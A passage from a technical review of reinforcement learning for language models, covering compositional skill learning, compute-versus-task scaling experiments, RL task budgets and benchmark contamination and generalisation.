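RL on the harder problems trained the model that had learned both methods to select the right one for each problem and apply it more accurately. RL never produced a method that was missing from the examples. The RL tasks and settings were the same in all three cases, so the 37-point difference between the final scores in the last two cases came from the earlier data. Scores on the easier problems before RL showed no sign of this difference. The OLMo 2 models that Mao and colleagues trained with random rewards showed a similar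 delayed effect.

The difficulty of the RL tasks also mattered. RL on problems of a difficulty the single-method models had already trained on made them slightly worse at harder problems. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' result that RL expands what a model can solve only when the tasks are slightly harder than those it can already solve.

### Predicting what RL can reach

Qu proposes two measurements that a developer could make before RL. The first is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. The second is how reliably it performs each component skill by itself, scored by its weakest skill. If the model already produces complete solutions, RL should make them more frequent. If it has only the component skills, the difficulty is in combining them. If it lacks a component skill, it needs other training first.

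Qu tested this on five-digit strings with two operations, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. Three small models were each prepared in six ways, giving 18 starting points. In nine cases the model had solved at least one held-out problem in 64 attempts, and RL improved all nine. In the other nine it had solved none, and eight stayed at zero. The exception was the Gemma model that had occasionally solved training problems. Whether a model had already solved a held-out problem therefore correctly predicted whether RL would improve it in 17 of 18 cases.

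The rule "RL works if the model has mastered both operations" is right in only 13 of the 18 cases. Two models with perfect scores on the separate operations gained nothing from RL. Three others went from under 1% to between 17% and 40%, although they almost always failed at the addition by itself. They had seen it only inside 300 examples of combinations, where they could use it. Qu accepts that the experiments don't establish that measuring components improves the prediction. The 18 cases are also closely related, so 17 correct predictions are weaker evidence than they would be if the cases were independent.

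### Where the experiments agree and disagree

In all these experiments, RL needs some successful attempts to learn from. Once it has them, it can make a model succeed on longer or unfamiliar combinations that the starting model rarely or never solved. But Cheng and colleagues found, as Yuan and colleagues had with strings, that further RL on the separate skills barely helped with the combined task. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that practice on combined tasks improved single skills more than practice on single skills improved combined tasks.

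Results differ on whether a model that knows the components can start combining them without any examples of doing so. Yuan and colleagues' model and Cheng and colleagues' model both did. But Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that RL on chains of three to five problems achieved nothing unless the earlier training had included chains of two.

The results may differ partly because RL began with tasks of different difficulty. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs of functions, which a model trained on single functions could sometimes solve, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with longer chains. Starting difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Qu's tasks included sequences of only two operations and two of the three models still never began to improve. Those models had fewer than 2 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion, and Llama may have had more general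 practice at following nested instructions during pretraining. Nobody has varied model size, starting difficulty and earlier data within one experiment, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

The results also differ on whether RL is necessary. Supervised training on pairs barely worked for Yuan and colleagues but produced most of the final score in *Compositional Self-Improvement*. The two used different kinds of examples, since Yuan and colleagues' model could learn only from its own correct answers, and it had few of those at the start. Training on good worked combinations from outside the model may achieve much of what RL did in their experiment.

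### Whether the pattern carries over to natural text

Nobody can list the component skills of a natural subject. One person might divide a proof into choosing a substitution, factorising and checking a special case, and another might divide it differently. Qu's models show that a test of components can mislead even when there are only two, both exactly defined. Natural text also rarely teaches skills one at a time. A model trained on enough algebra to learn factorising has probably been trained on many solutions that combine it with other skills, so a given combination is more likely to be rare in the training data than absent.

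The success rate on complete attempts is easier to use because measuring it requires no list of skills. If the people Barber and Denain interviewed are typical, AI developers already use it to select RL tasks. When a model never succeeds, Qu suggests giving it the first part of a correct solution and measuring how often it can finish. A large improvement would suggest that the model has the later skills but can't reach the point where it needs them.

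The closest test in a real subject is *OMEGA* (2025), which used mathematics. RL on two separate skills often brought accuracy on each above 69%, but in almost all cases the model then failed on problems that needed both. The exceptions involved closely related skills. Yuan and colleagues attribute the failures to training that included no combined problems, which would match their own result for single functions. The experiment supports the finding that training on components alone is not enough, but it doesn't test the finding that practice on some combinations prepares a model for others.

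There is better evidence from real models that RL depends on earlier data. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Llama models, which usually respond less well to RL than Qwen models, caught up with stronger Qwen models after mid-training on structured reasoning text. This comparison doesn't require knowing exactly which skills the text supplied.

The 1% threshold is unlikely to apply to large pretraining runs. In a run of 10 trillion tokens, 1% would be 100 billion tokens, and few specialised skills could have that much text. If the number of examples matters rather than their share, the 100 million tokens in Zhang and colleagues' experiment would be 0.001% of such a run. A model with broad pretraining may need far less, since 300 examples of combinations were enough to get Qu's models started. Zhang and colleagues' models were trained only on generated word problems, so they had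 little else to build on.

Size could also help because a frontier model has already learned very many skills and probably succeeds at least occasionally on most short problems in mathematics or programming. Lack of a first success is more likely to be the obstacle in long tasks, or in work that people seldom write down. For long tasks, the path-finding experiment suggests supplying shorter versions that require the same habits. Work that is seldom written down is harder because the developer may first have to find out what its components are.

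## Varying the number of reinforcement learning tasks and the compute separately

The experiments with invented skills show that the choice of RL tasks affects what a model learns, but not how much of a gain comes from having more tasks and how much from practising longer on the same ones. To find out, researchers have to vary the two separately. This is easier in RL than in pretraining, because a model can attempt one task any number of times and write something different each time.

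RL compute is roughly

C ≈ 8N × K × m × g × ℓ

Here N is the number of parameters, K the number of distinct tasks, m the number of passes through them, g the number of attempts at each task per pass, and ℓ the average length of an attempt in tokens. The factor of 8 is the sum of about 2 operations per parameter to generate a token and 6 to learn from it. An experimenter can keep K fixed and raise the compute C by increasing m, g or ℓ, or keep C fixed and vary the balance between tasks and passes, for example by comparing ten passes over 10,000 tasks with one pass over 100,000.

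If scores keep rising as the model trains on the same tasks with more compute, the gain is compute-driven. If scores level off, and new tasks then raise them again for the same compute, the further gain is data-driven. A plateau alone doesn't prove that the model needs new tasks, because a flaw in the training method can also stop progress.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied the compute side with more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one chip). In most runs, a model with 8 billion parameters practised on about 52,000 mathematics problems, and extra compute went into more passes over them. The success rate on 1,000 held-out problems closely followed

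R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling, the rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, a model makes 90% of its possible gain by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times, after which more compute on the same tasks adds almost nothing.

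The formula predicted long runs well. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and the next 50,000 followed the predicted curve towards a ceiling of about 0.645. Fitted to the same data, a power law (the usual form for pretraining) wrongly predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

Calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing the loss function, which turns scores into parameter updates, also raised it considerably. Larger batches and longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Other choices, including how to normalise the scores and how to divide the work between the chips that generate attempts and those that learn from them, mostly affected speed. The fitted ceiling varied by up to 0.015 across three identical runs, so Khatri and colleagues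 regard differences below 0.02 as noise.

Whether a choice affects the ceiling or only the speed depends on the rest of the recipe. When the researchers combined the best choices and then reversed one at a time, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. With the other choices in place, even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Someone who had seen only the original run level off near 0.52 might have added more problems when the obstacle was rounding error.

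Khatri and colleagues never varied the size of the problem set, so the study does not show how much new problems would have helped. They did vary the makeup of each batch, from 8 attempts at each of many problems to 32 attempts at each of fewer, and the curves hardly changed. But the model still trained on the same set of problems over the whole run.

### Reusing the same problems

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) varied the number of problems in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and measured the error rate on 500 held-out problems. According to their fit for base models, ten times as much RL compute cuts the error rate by about 10% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 23% for a 72-billion-parameter model. These curves don't separate compute from data, because a model that works through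 more problems uses more of both. Tan and colleagues show that the error rate must then fall at the same rate whether it is plotted against compute or the number of problems.

To separate the two, they fixed the total number of times the model trained on a problem and varied how many of those problems were distinct. One run might use every problem once, and another might use a twenty-fifth of them 25 times. Repeating problems up to 25 times did not significantly worsen the final error rate, so having up to 25 times as many distinct problems brought almost no data-driven gain. At 100 repeats, the model clearly overfitted.

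Repeated text loses its value sooner in pretraining. In Chai and Xiong's formula, the average value of repeated tokens falls by half after about ten passes. RL tasks can probably be repeated more often because the model writes new attempts on every pass. But the limit may not be far above 25 passes, since Yue and colleagues' model did much better on its training problems than on held-out ones after about 29.

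More attempts at each problem can also partly make up for having fewer problems. With the number of distinct problems fixed, Tan and colleagues got the best results from 32 attempts per problem, the most they tried. When they fixed compute instead, the best number of attempts per problem was higher for larger budgets.

All the problems in the reuse experiment came from one mathematics collection, and every subset had the same mix of difficulty. The experiment therefore tested whether a model needs more problems of the same kind, not whether it needs other kinds. After the training, scores on programming and science questions barely changed, and some larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

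### A million attempts at one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reduced the stock of tasks to a single problem, and tried this with several different problems. One is about the wind pressure on a sail. The difficult step is the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70, although the answer key has 12.8. Before any RL, the model already gave 12.7 or 12.70 in 58% of its attempts. Another is a geometry problem. These are results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B:

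| RL tasks | MATH-500 (%) | Average of six mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| The geometry problem | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| The geometry and sail problems | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209 problems, including both | 73.6 | 35.9 |

When trained on the sail problem, the model learned to give the expected answer almost every time within 100 steps, yet its average test score rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. With the geometry problem, the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, also long after the model had learned the problem. Each step included 1,024 attempts. After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts, the model's answers to the sail problem began to fill with meaningless text in several languages, while its answers to test questions stayed readable and accurate.

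Learning can continue even when the model succeeds almost every time, because it still has some failures to learn from. At a success rate of 99%, about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one failure, or about 10 of the 128 groups in each step. The training also included an entropy term, which encourages varied answers. Without it, scores improved little after step 150.

The later gains are about as purely compute-driven as a gain in RL can be, since the only task stayed the same. But much of the initial jump didn't depend on rewarding correct answers. Training on the sail problem with the entropy term alone raised the MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 63.4% in 20 steps, a gain of 27 points, compared with 38 when correct answers earned a reward. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement from some problems to better answer formatting, and find that formatting also accounts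 for a large part of the gain from the full set. The random-reward experiments on the same family of models also suggest that some of the gain doesn't depend on rewarding correct answers.

Other models gained less. The average score of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters rose from 17.5% to 19.0% with one problem and to 19.8% with 1,209. A small Qwen model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 gained 6.9 points from one problem, 10.5 from sixteen, and more from the full set. One problem may be enough to bring out habits a model already has, but a model that already uses them needs more tasks to improve.

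*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the result to other sciences. Training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem improved scores in physics, chemistry and biology, and training on an artificial problem that mixed subjects improved them more. A model can't learn chemistry from one mathematics problem, so the chemistry knowledge behind the higher scores must have come from earlier training.

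### Plateaus that new tasks lifted

A model that has already had a lot of RL provides a better test of whether new tasks matter. Two groups used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had been trained with the ProRL recipe for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems, until its scores levelled off. Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026), in *Golden Goose*, found that only about a quarter of those problems still produced both successes and failures; the model learned nothing from the rest.

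Lu and colleagues made over 700,000 new tasks from text that an automatic grader normally can't use, such as textbook explanations and mathematical proofs. GPT-5 removed a few important steps from each passage and wrote plausible wrong replacements. The model in training had to pick the original steps from a list, so a program could check its choice. The researchers then trained the model for another 1,100 GPU-hours. Scores rose by 2.7 points in mathematics, 2.1 in programming and 3.5 in science with the new tasks added, compared with 0.6, 1.0 and 0.1 with the old tasks alone.

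A stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, levelled off on the old tasks after only about 300 steps:

| Test | Before RL (%) | 333 steps, old tasks (%) | 156 more steps, old tasks (%) | 270 more steps, new tasks added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, six tests | 68.2 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 73.8 |
| Programming, six tests | 42.6 | 53.5 | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 60.3 | 64.4 | 62.9 | 66.8 |
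| Reasoning puzzles | 34.0 | 80.1 | 81.1 | 81.3 |

The run with new tasks was longer, but that is unlikely to explain its lead in mathematics and science, where more training on the old tasks made the model worse. Lu and colleagues also cite the puzzle results as a sign that the new tasks improved skills those tasks didn't cover. This evidence is weak, because the model did almost as well on the puzzles when trained on the old tasks alone.

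*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and added 400 environments, each a program that generates and grades problems of one type, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku. When the model got 90% of the hardest current problems in an environment right, the program began generating harder ones. After about 1,100 GPU-hours, the average score on six tests rose by 3.37 points. Continued training on the old problems added only 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours. This comparison is less controlled than Lu and colleagues' because another team trained the comparison model, so the methods may have differed as well as the problems.

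Both results fit the definition of a data-driven gain, but more compute might also have raised the plateau. Lu and colleagues mention BroRL, a proposal to make many more attempts at each old problem. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. A group of 16 attempts has only a 15% chance of containing a success, so the problem usually looks impossible. With 512 attempts, the chance is over 99%. More attempts could therefore make some of the discarded problems useful again, though not those the model always solves. Neither team compared adding new tasks with greatly increasing the number of attempts at the old ones.

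### More problems or more kinds of problem

Zeng and colleagues also tested variety by itself. They trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments with the same settings, then tested them on 50 environments not used in training. All four models they tried did better with more environments. Even one environment could generate unlimited problems, so the improvement came from having more kinds of problem. Compute was only approximately equal, because the training program discarded problems on which all attempts succeeded or all failed, and generated attempts at other problems until it had a full batch. The number of discarded attempts may have differed between the sets of environments.

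This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding that the number of distinct problems hardly matters. They removed problems from a single mathematics collection without much changing its range of subjects, while Zeng and colleagues added new types of problem. Of the kinds of new data distinguished earlier, coverage helped more than quantity, which made little difference.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) also gives evidence that varied tasks help. It compares training Llama 3.1 8B on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training it on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments. The smaller, more varied set led to better results on mathematics tests and a higher pass@10 in programming. Because one set was real and the other synthetic, variety may not fully explain the gains.

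In *EnvFactory* (2026), models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters got better at using software tools as the number of environments grew from 50 to 75 and then 85. The last increase brought a smaller gain, but it added only 10 environments rather than 25, so the smaller gain isn't good evidence of diminishing returns. Larger sets probably also meant more training, in which case the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of data.

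A developer could double its number of tasks without adding a new environment or a new harness, the software through which a model acts. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) uses "task scaling" only for adding new goals within an unchanged environment, which should mainly help the model in that environment. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the harness as something else to vary.

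### Whether better tasks would speed up progress

Ryan Greenblatt's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Redwood Research, 2025) argued against the expectation that better RL tasks would cause a sudden jump in ability. Some people expected this jump because they thought AI companies had greatly increased RL compute but were using it on poor tasks, so progress would accelerate once the companies obtained good ones. Greenblatt thought better tasks had probably already driven a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025. A steady trend is the sum of many advances that each look large to the people working on them, and it would slow if new ones stopped coming. Better tasks could therefore cause much of one year's progress without making it faster than the year before.

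One objection is that the companies had only just begun to take tasks seriously, so most of the benefit was still to come. Greenblatt replied that the extra effort would be diverted from other work that was nearly as useful. Progress would speed up only if tasks were a much better use of effort than the alternatives, and Greenblatt saw little public evidence of that. Another objection is that AI systems would soon build good tasks themselves. Greenblatt expected their contribution to grow gradually, because they can help people build mediocre tasks long before they can build good ones alone.

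Greenblatt's argument is compatible with Millidge's data view, since it concerns the speed of progress and not its cause. It also relies on a judgement about how much improvements in tasks had contributed, which nobody outside the companies has measured. Anthropic's progress sped up within months, which counts against the expectation of a steady trend. But METR attributes most of that acceleration to AI systems doing research, and a larger model may have contributed too, so the acceleration doesn't show that better tasks produced the jump Greenblatt doubted.

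### What laboratories spend on tasks

Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Their interviewees described contracts worth hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars a quarter. A copy of a website for a model to practise on costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned a price of around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack.

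At $1,000 per task, $1 billion would buy a million tasks. Greenblatt guessed that training on one hard programming task costs $10 to $1,000 in compute, which is less than Mechanize's estimate. He argued that it makes sense to spend a similar amount on the task itself.

These sums don't measure how much the tasks improve a model. Exclusive rights make a task four to five times as expensive, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees, but a model learns the same from the task with or without them. Companies also build tasks in-house, and that work doesn't appear in suppliers' revenue. Some of what they buy is useless, and one researcher complained of buggy website copies.

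Zeng and colleagues give an example in which the more expensive data was less effective. DeepMath-103K, a collection of mathematics problems, took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build. They wrote their own 400 environments by hand, which they describe as far cheaper, though they did not estimate the cost of their own time. In otherwise identical training runs, the model trained in their environments scored about 2 points higher on average than the one trained on DeepMath-103K.

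Comparing the task budget with the compute budget doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain, because each is of little use without the other. A company might spend $1 billion on tasks and $10 billion on running them, but without the tasks there would be no RL gain at all. Dividing the gain requires knowing how much the score would change with a few more tasks or a little more compute, which can't be worked out from spending totals.

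Industry observers draw different conclusions from the same expansion of RL. SemiAnalysis wrote in January 2026 that major gains were coming from more RL compute. The same month, Barber and Denain called task creation a key bottleneck and warned that without good tasks, much of the extra compute could be wasted. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in RL compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3, but OpenAI hasn't published how many RL tasks it used to train either model.

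## Tests that resemble the training data and tests that do not

New training tasks can raise a benchmark score because they teach something general or because they resemble the benchmark. The closer the resemblance, the weaker the evidence that the model has also improved at other work. Suppose a test question asks for the average speed of a train that covers 120 kilometres in an hour and a half. The training data might contain:

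| Closest training material | Example | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | The same question, word for word | Search for matching strings |
| A paraphrase | A cyclist who rides 120 km in 90 minutes | Compare meanings, with a model as judge |
| Questions of the same type | Other word problems with a number as the answer | Give every model the same practice, then compare |
| The same subject | A textbook chapter on speed and distance | Test on problems further and further from the training set |
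| Other subjects only | Chemistry or contract law | Train on one subject and test on another |

Only exact copies and paraphrases count as contamination, but the other kinds of closeness also affect scores.

### Exact copies

Developers look for exact copies of test questions by searching the training data for long strings from the test. OpenAI searched for 13 matching words in a row for GPT-3 and 50 matching characters in a row for GPT-4. When the training data is private, outsiders can only check whether a model completes test questions from memory, as Qwen2.5 did with MATH-500.

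Even a careful developer can miss copies of test questions in its training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2. The RL data contained at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reported scores, even though the team had filtered its data for test questions. Outsiders could find the copies only because the data was public. The team has since fixed the error.

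### Paraphrases

A string search can miss paraphrases because they share few words with the test question. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. To find such examples, they used a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. They processed 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its later training data, then selected the examples closest to each test question. A language model judged whether each pair was a duplicate, and a stronger one rechecked the pairs it flagged.

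Researchers found at least one duplicate for every exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a collection from programming contests. Filters that developers have described publicly each removed no more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

The 76% figure is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. With 100 candidates per problem, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce at least one false match for 63% of problems. A manual check found that the first judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs, though the second judge should have caught many of these. The first judge also missed nearly a third of one kind of CodeForces duplicate, and the search covered little of the pretraining data, both of which would lower the figure. The MBPP result is more reliable, because about 40% of its close matches were duplicates.

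To measure the effect on scores, they split three benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of one half, with worked answers by Claude Opus 4.5. These are the gains in percentage points:

| Benchmark and training text | Practised half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (puzzles in story form), copies | 21.9 | 21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, rewritten | 21.5 | 21.9 | 1.5 |
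| ZebraLogic, copies | 11.5 | 6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, rewritten | 2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MBPP, copies | 16.6 | 2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, rewritten | 8.7 | 7.2 | 11.7 |

Training on copies of MBPP exercises improved scores mostly on those exercises, as one would expect from memorisation. Training on half of the MuSR questions improved scores just as much on the other half, so comparing the two halves would not have revealed the contamination. Training on text that was merely similar to the MuSR questions made almost no difference.

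Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow if it appears on other questions in the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. Their evidence that the gains are shallow is weak. Olmo 3 scored only 28% on the benchmark paired with MuSR, barely better than guessing, so that test may have been too hard to show an improvement. The benchmark paired with ZebraLogic contains science questions, not logic puzzles. The only close match was HumanEval, which, like MBPP, consists of short Python problems, and the rewritten MBPP exercises raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points.

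They also tried a more realistic rate of duplication. In Olmo 3's data, about four in every 10,000 examples duplicated any given MBPP exercise. To match that rate, they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with rewritten MuSR questions, four for each of 125 originals. After ten passes over this data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other MuSR questions than the same models trained without the duplicates. This rate is probably too high for most benchmarks, because MBPP consists of very common exercises, and the search of Olmo 3's data found no natural duplicates of MuSR.

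Paraphrases are easier to find in RL data because the task sets are much smaller. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares each of its 1,535 training tasks with each of 3,251 test questions, about 5 million pairs, to find exact matches, near matches and matches in meaning.

### Questions of the same type

Developers can train a model for a test without using any version of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. A developer might add questions and answers to the pretraining text, or choose the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) does this openly, using a classifier to select web documents similar to benchmark questions. This isn't cheating,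 but it makes models hard to compare because some have had more of this training than others.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same practice before the test. They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted

A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, r is the score from guessing, and c is the value of log C at which models begin to beat guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. Around that date, developers began to report practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining.

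The newer models led the older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the two groups differed by only about half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant, and compute explained about 99% of the variation in MMLU scores and 96% in GSM8K scores. When the researchers gave the same training only to older models, those models gained leads of the original size over models without it.

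Much of the newer models' lead on MMLU came from its lettered options. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers instead, as OLMES allows, the lead fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. On HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge (a set of school science questions), newer models had almost no lead in the usual full-answer format but led by 11 to 12 points when the questions had lettered options. Both versions used the same questions, so memorising them can't explain the difference.

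Training on practice questions can also make models seem to need much less compute. Older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. After training on 64,000 practice questions, they did so at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 23 times less.

These results support Millidge's view for this period, because the newer models' lead at equal compute came almost entirely from what they had been trained on. They don't rule out a modest gain from better methods. The standard error on the remaining GSM8K lead was 3.2 points, so the study could have missed a real lead of up to about 6 points. The newer models may also have been better at mathematics itself until the older ones caught up, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches mathematics as well as a format.

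### Later uses of equal practice

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, training each model separately for each benchmark. It used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well the benchmarks agreed on the ranking of the models. Equal practice raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better 76% of the time before the training and 88% after it.

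After this practice, one underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores. A base model's perplexity before the practice also predicted its score afterwards. So when models with equal loss got unequal scores, some of the gaps may reflect differences in practice that a little extra training would remove. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and the practice was supervised training on single benchmarks, so these results may not hold for the long tasks that frontier models now learn through RL.

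In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) used RL to give reasoning models and their base models equal practice before testing them. Each model trained on one question with a known answer and then on the test questions without their answers, earning a reward whenever it gave its own most common answer. Before this practice, published reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led their base model by 27 points on average. Afterward, the lead almost vanished, and Llama models showed a similar pattern. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation adds skills.

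When Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the test questions, without answers, and tested them on the rest, the models did about equally well on both halves. This suggests that having seen the test questions does not explain the good scores. A better objection to the experiment is that this practice is itself reinforcement learning (RL). So although the experiment shows how little practice a base model needs to catch up with models that have had RL, it does not show that their RL achieved nothing.

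### New questions on the same subject

Most benchmarks come with separate training and test questions, and researchers usually treat a good score on the test questions as evidence of generalisation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, checked how much this separation matters. They trained one copy of a model on the training questions and another on the test questions themselves, then calculated

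gap = (P_test − P_train) / P_test

where P_test is the test accuracy of the model trained on the test questions, and P_train that of the model trained on the training questions. A large gap would mean that the test contains something the training questions don't teach. These are their results for RL on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Benchmark | Before RL (%) | RL on training questions (%) | RL on test questions (%) | Gap (%) |
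|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.1 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.2 |
| DeepScaler (mathematics) | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.7 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.5 |

Training on the test questions gave almost no advantage. The advantage was also small with another RL algorithm, with a Llama model and in other subjects. Chen and colleagues conclude that a score on unseen questions is no longer enough to measure generalisation, because the unseen questions are too similar to the training questions.

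But a gap near zero also means that the model generalised almost perfectly within the benchmark, which is the purpose of training. The gap may also depend on the length of training. These models made only five passes over their questions, whereas Yue and colleagues' model made many more and did much better on its training problems than on held-out ones.

The gaps were much larger with supervised training, up to 36%. This comparison is less useful than it looks because the supervised training mostly harmed the models. In seven of eight cases, even a model trained on the test questions scored no higher than it had before training.

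Chen and colleagues then tried tests that differ more from the training data. They sorted MATH problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a model on each level. The five models had nearly the same average score across all levels, between 78.6% and 80.1%, but the averages did not reflect a weakness on hard problems. Models trained on other levels trailed the model trained on the tested level by only 2.6 points on the easiest problems, compared with 9.1 points on the hardest.

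In another test, they trained models on 2,000 problems with similar meanings and measured the gain on problems at increasing distance from that set. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.3 points on the closest problems, 5.0 at medium distance and 1.3 on the next group, and lost 2.5 on the most distant. A 3-billion-parameter model showed the same decline. Each group had only 80 problems, so the 2.5-point loss is a difference of two problems and may be chance. The steady decline in both models is better evidence that the training helps less on more distant problems.

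The last test replaced a familiar rule with an invented one, such as a different order of arithmetic operations. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the altered ones, and it sometimes ignored the new rule. It still applied the new rule correctly in about two cases out of five, so Chen and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as recitation instead of reasoning. They report these scores only for models after RL, so RL may not have caused the weakness.

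A test can also be too far from the training data to be useful. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, spreads individual rules across five training tasks and recombines them in five test tasks set in the same business. An agent could succeed by reusing a template if the training tasks demonstrated the whole procedure, but if they had nothing in common with the test, a failure to improve would be weak evidence about the agent's ability to learn.

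### Reinforcement learning on mathematics, tested elsewhere

Stronger evidence of generalisation comes from training on one subject and testing on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 20 open reasoning models and found that many that did well in mathematics had not improved in other subjects. Models trained with RL usually transferred better than those trained on written solutions.

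These models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics problems, either by RL or by supervised training on a larger model's solutions:

| Test | Base (%) | After RL (%) | After supervised training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, four tests | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
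| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning, four tests | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

RL on mathematics improved the results in every row, while supervised training made several worse. Huan and colleagues found that RL changed the model's token probabilities much less than supervised training did, which may be why the model kept more of its earlier abilities.

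They summarise transfer in an index, the average relative gain on other tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. For the RL model, the index was about 80% on the four other reasoning tests, but it would be about 15% without ACPBench, where the score rose sixfold from a very low start. RL and supervised training raised the ACPBench score to a similar level, so the base model had probably failed to give its answers in the expected form. If so, much of the apparent transfer is the kind of gain that disappears when models have had equal practice. The 11-point gain in programming is harder to explain this way, because supervised training on the same problems lowered the programming score.

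Later studies are less favourable. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) tracked a model during RL on mathematics and found that its mathematics improved while its scores in other subjects fell. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) did find that RL preserves other skills better than supervised training, but it found only limited gains outside mathematics. The starting model seems to matter a great deal. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), RL on identical mathematics data changed the scores of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 in opposite directions on many other tasks.

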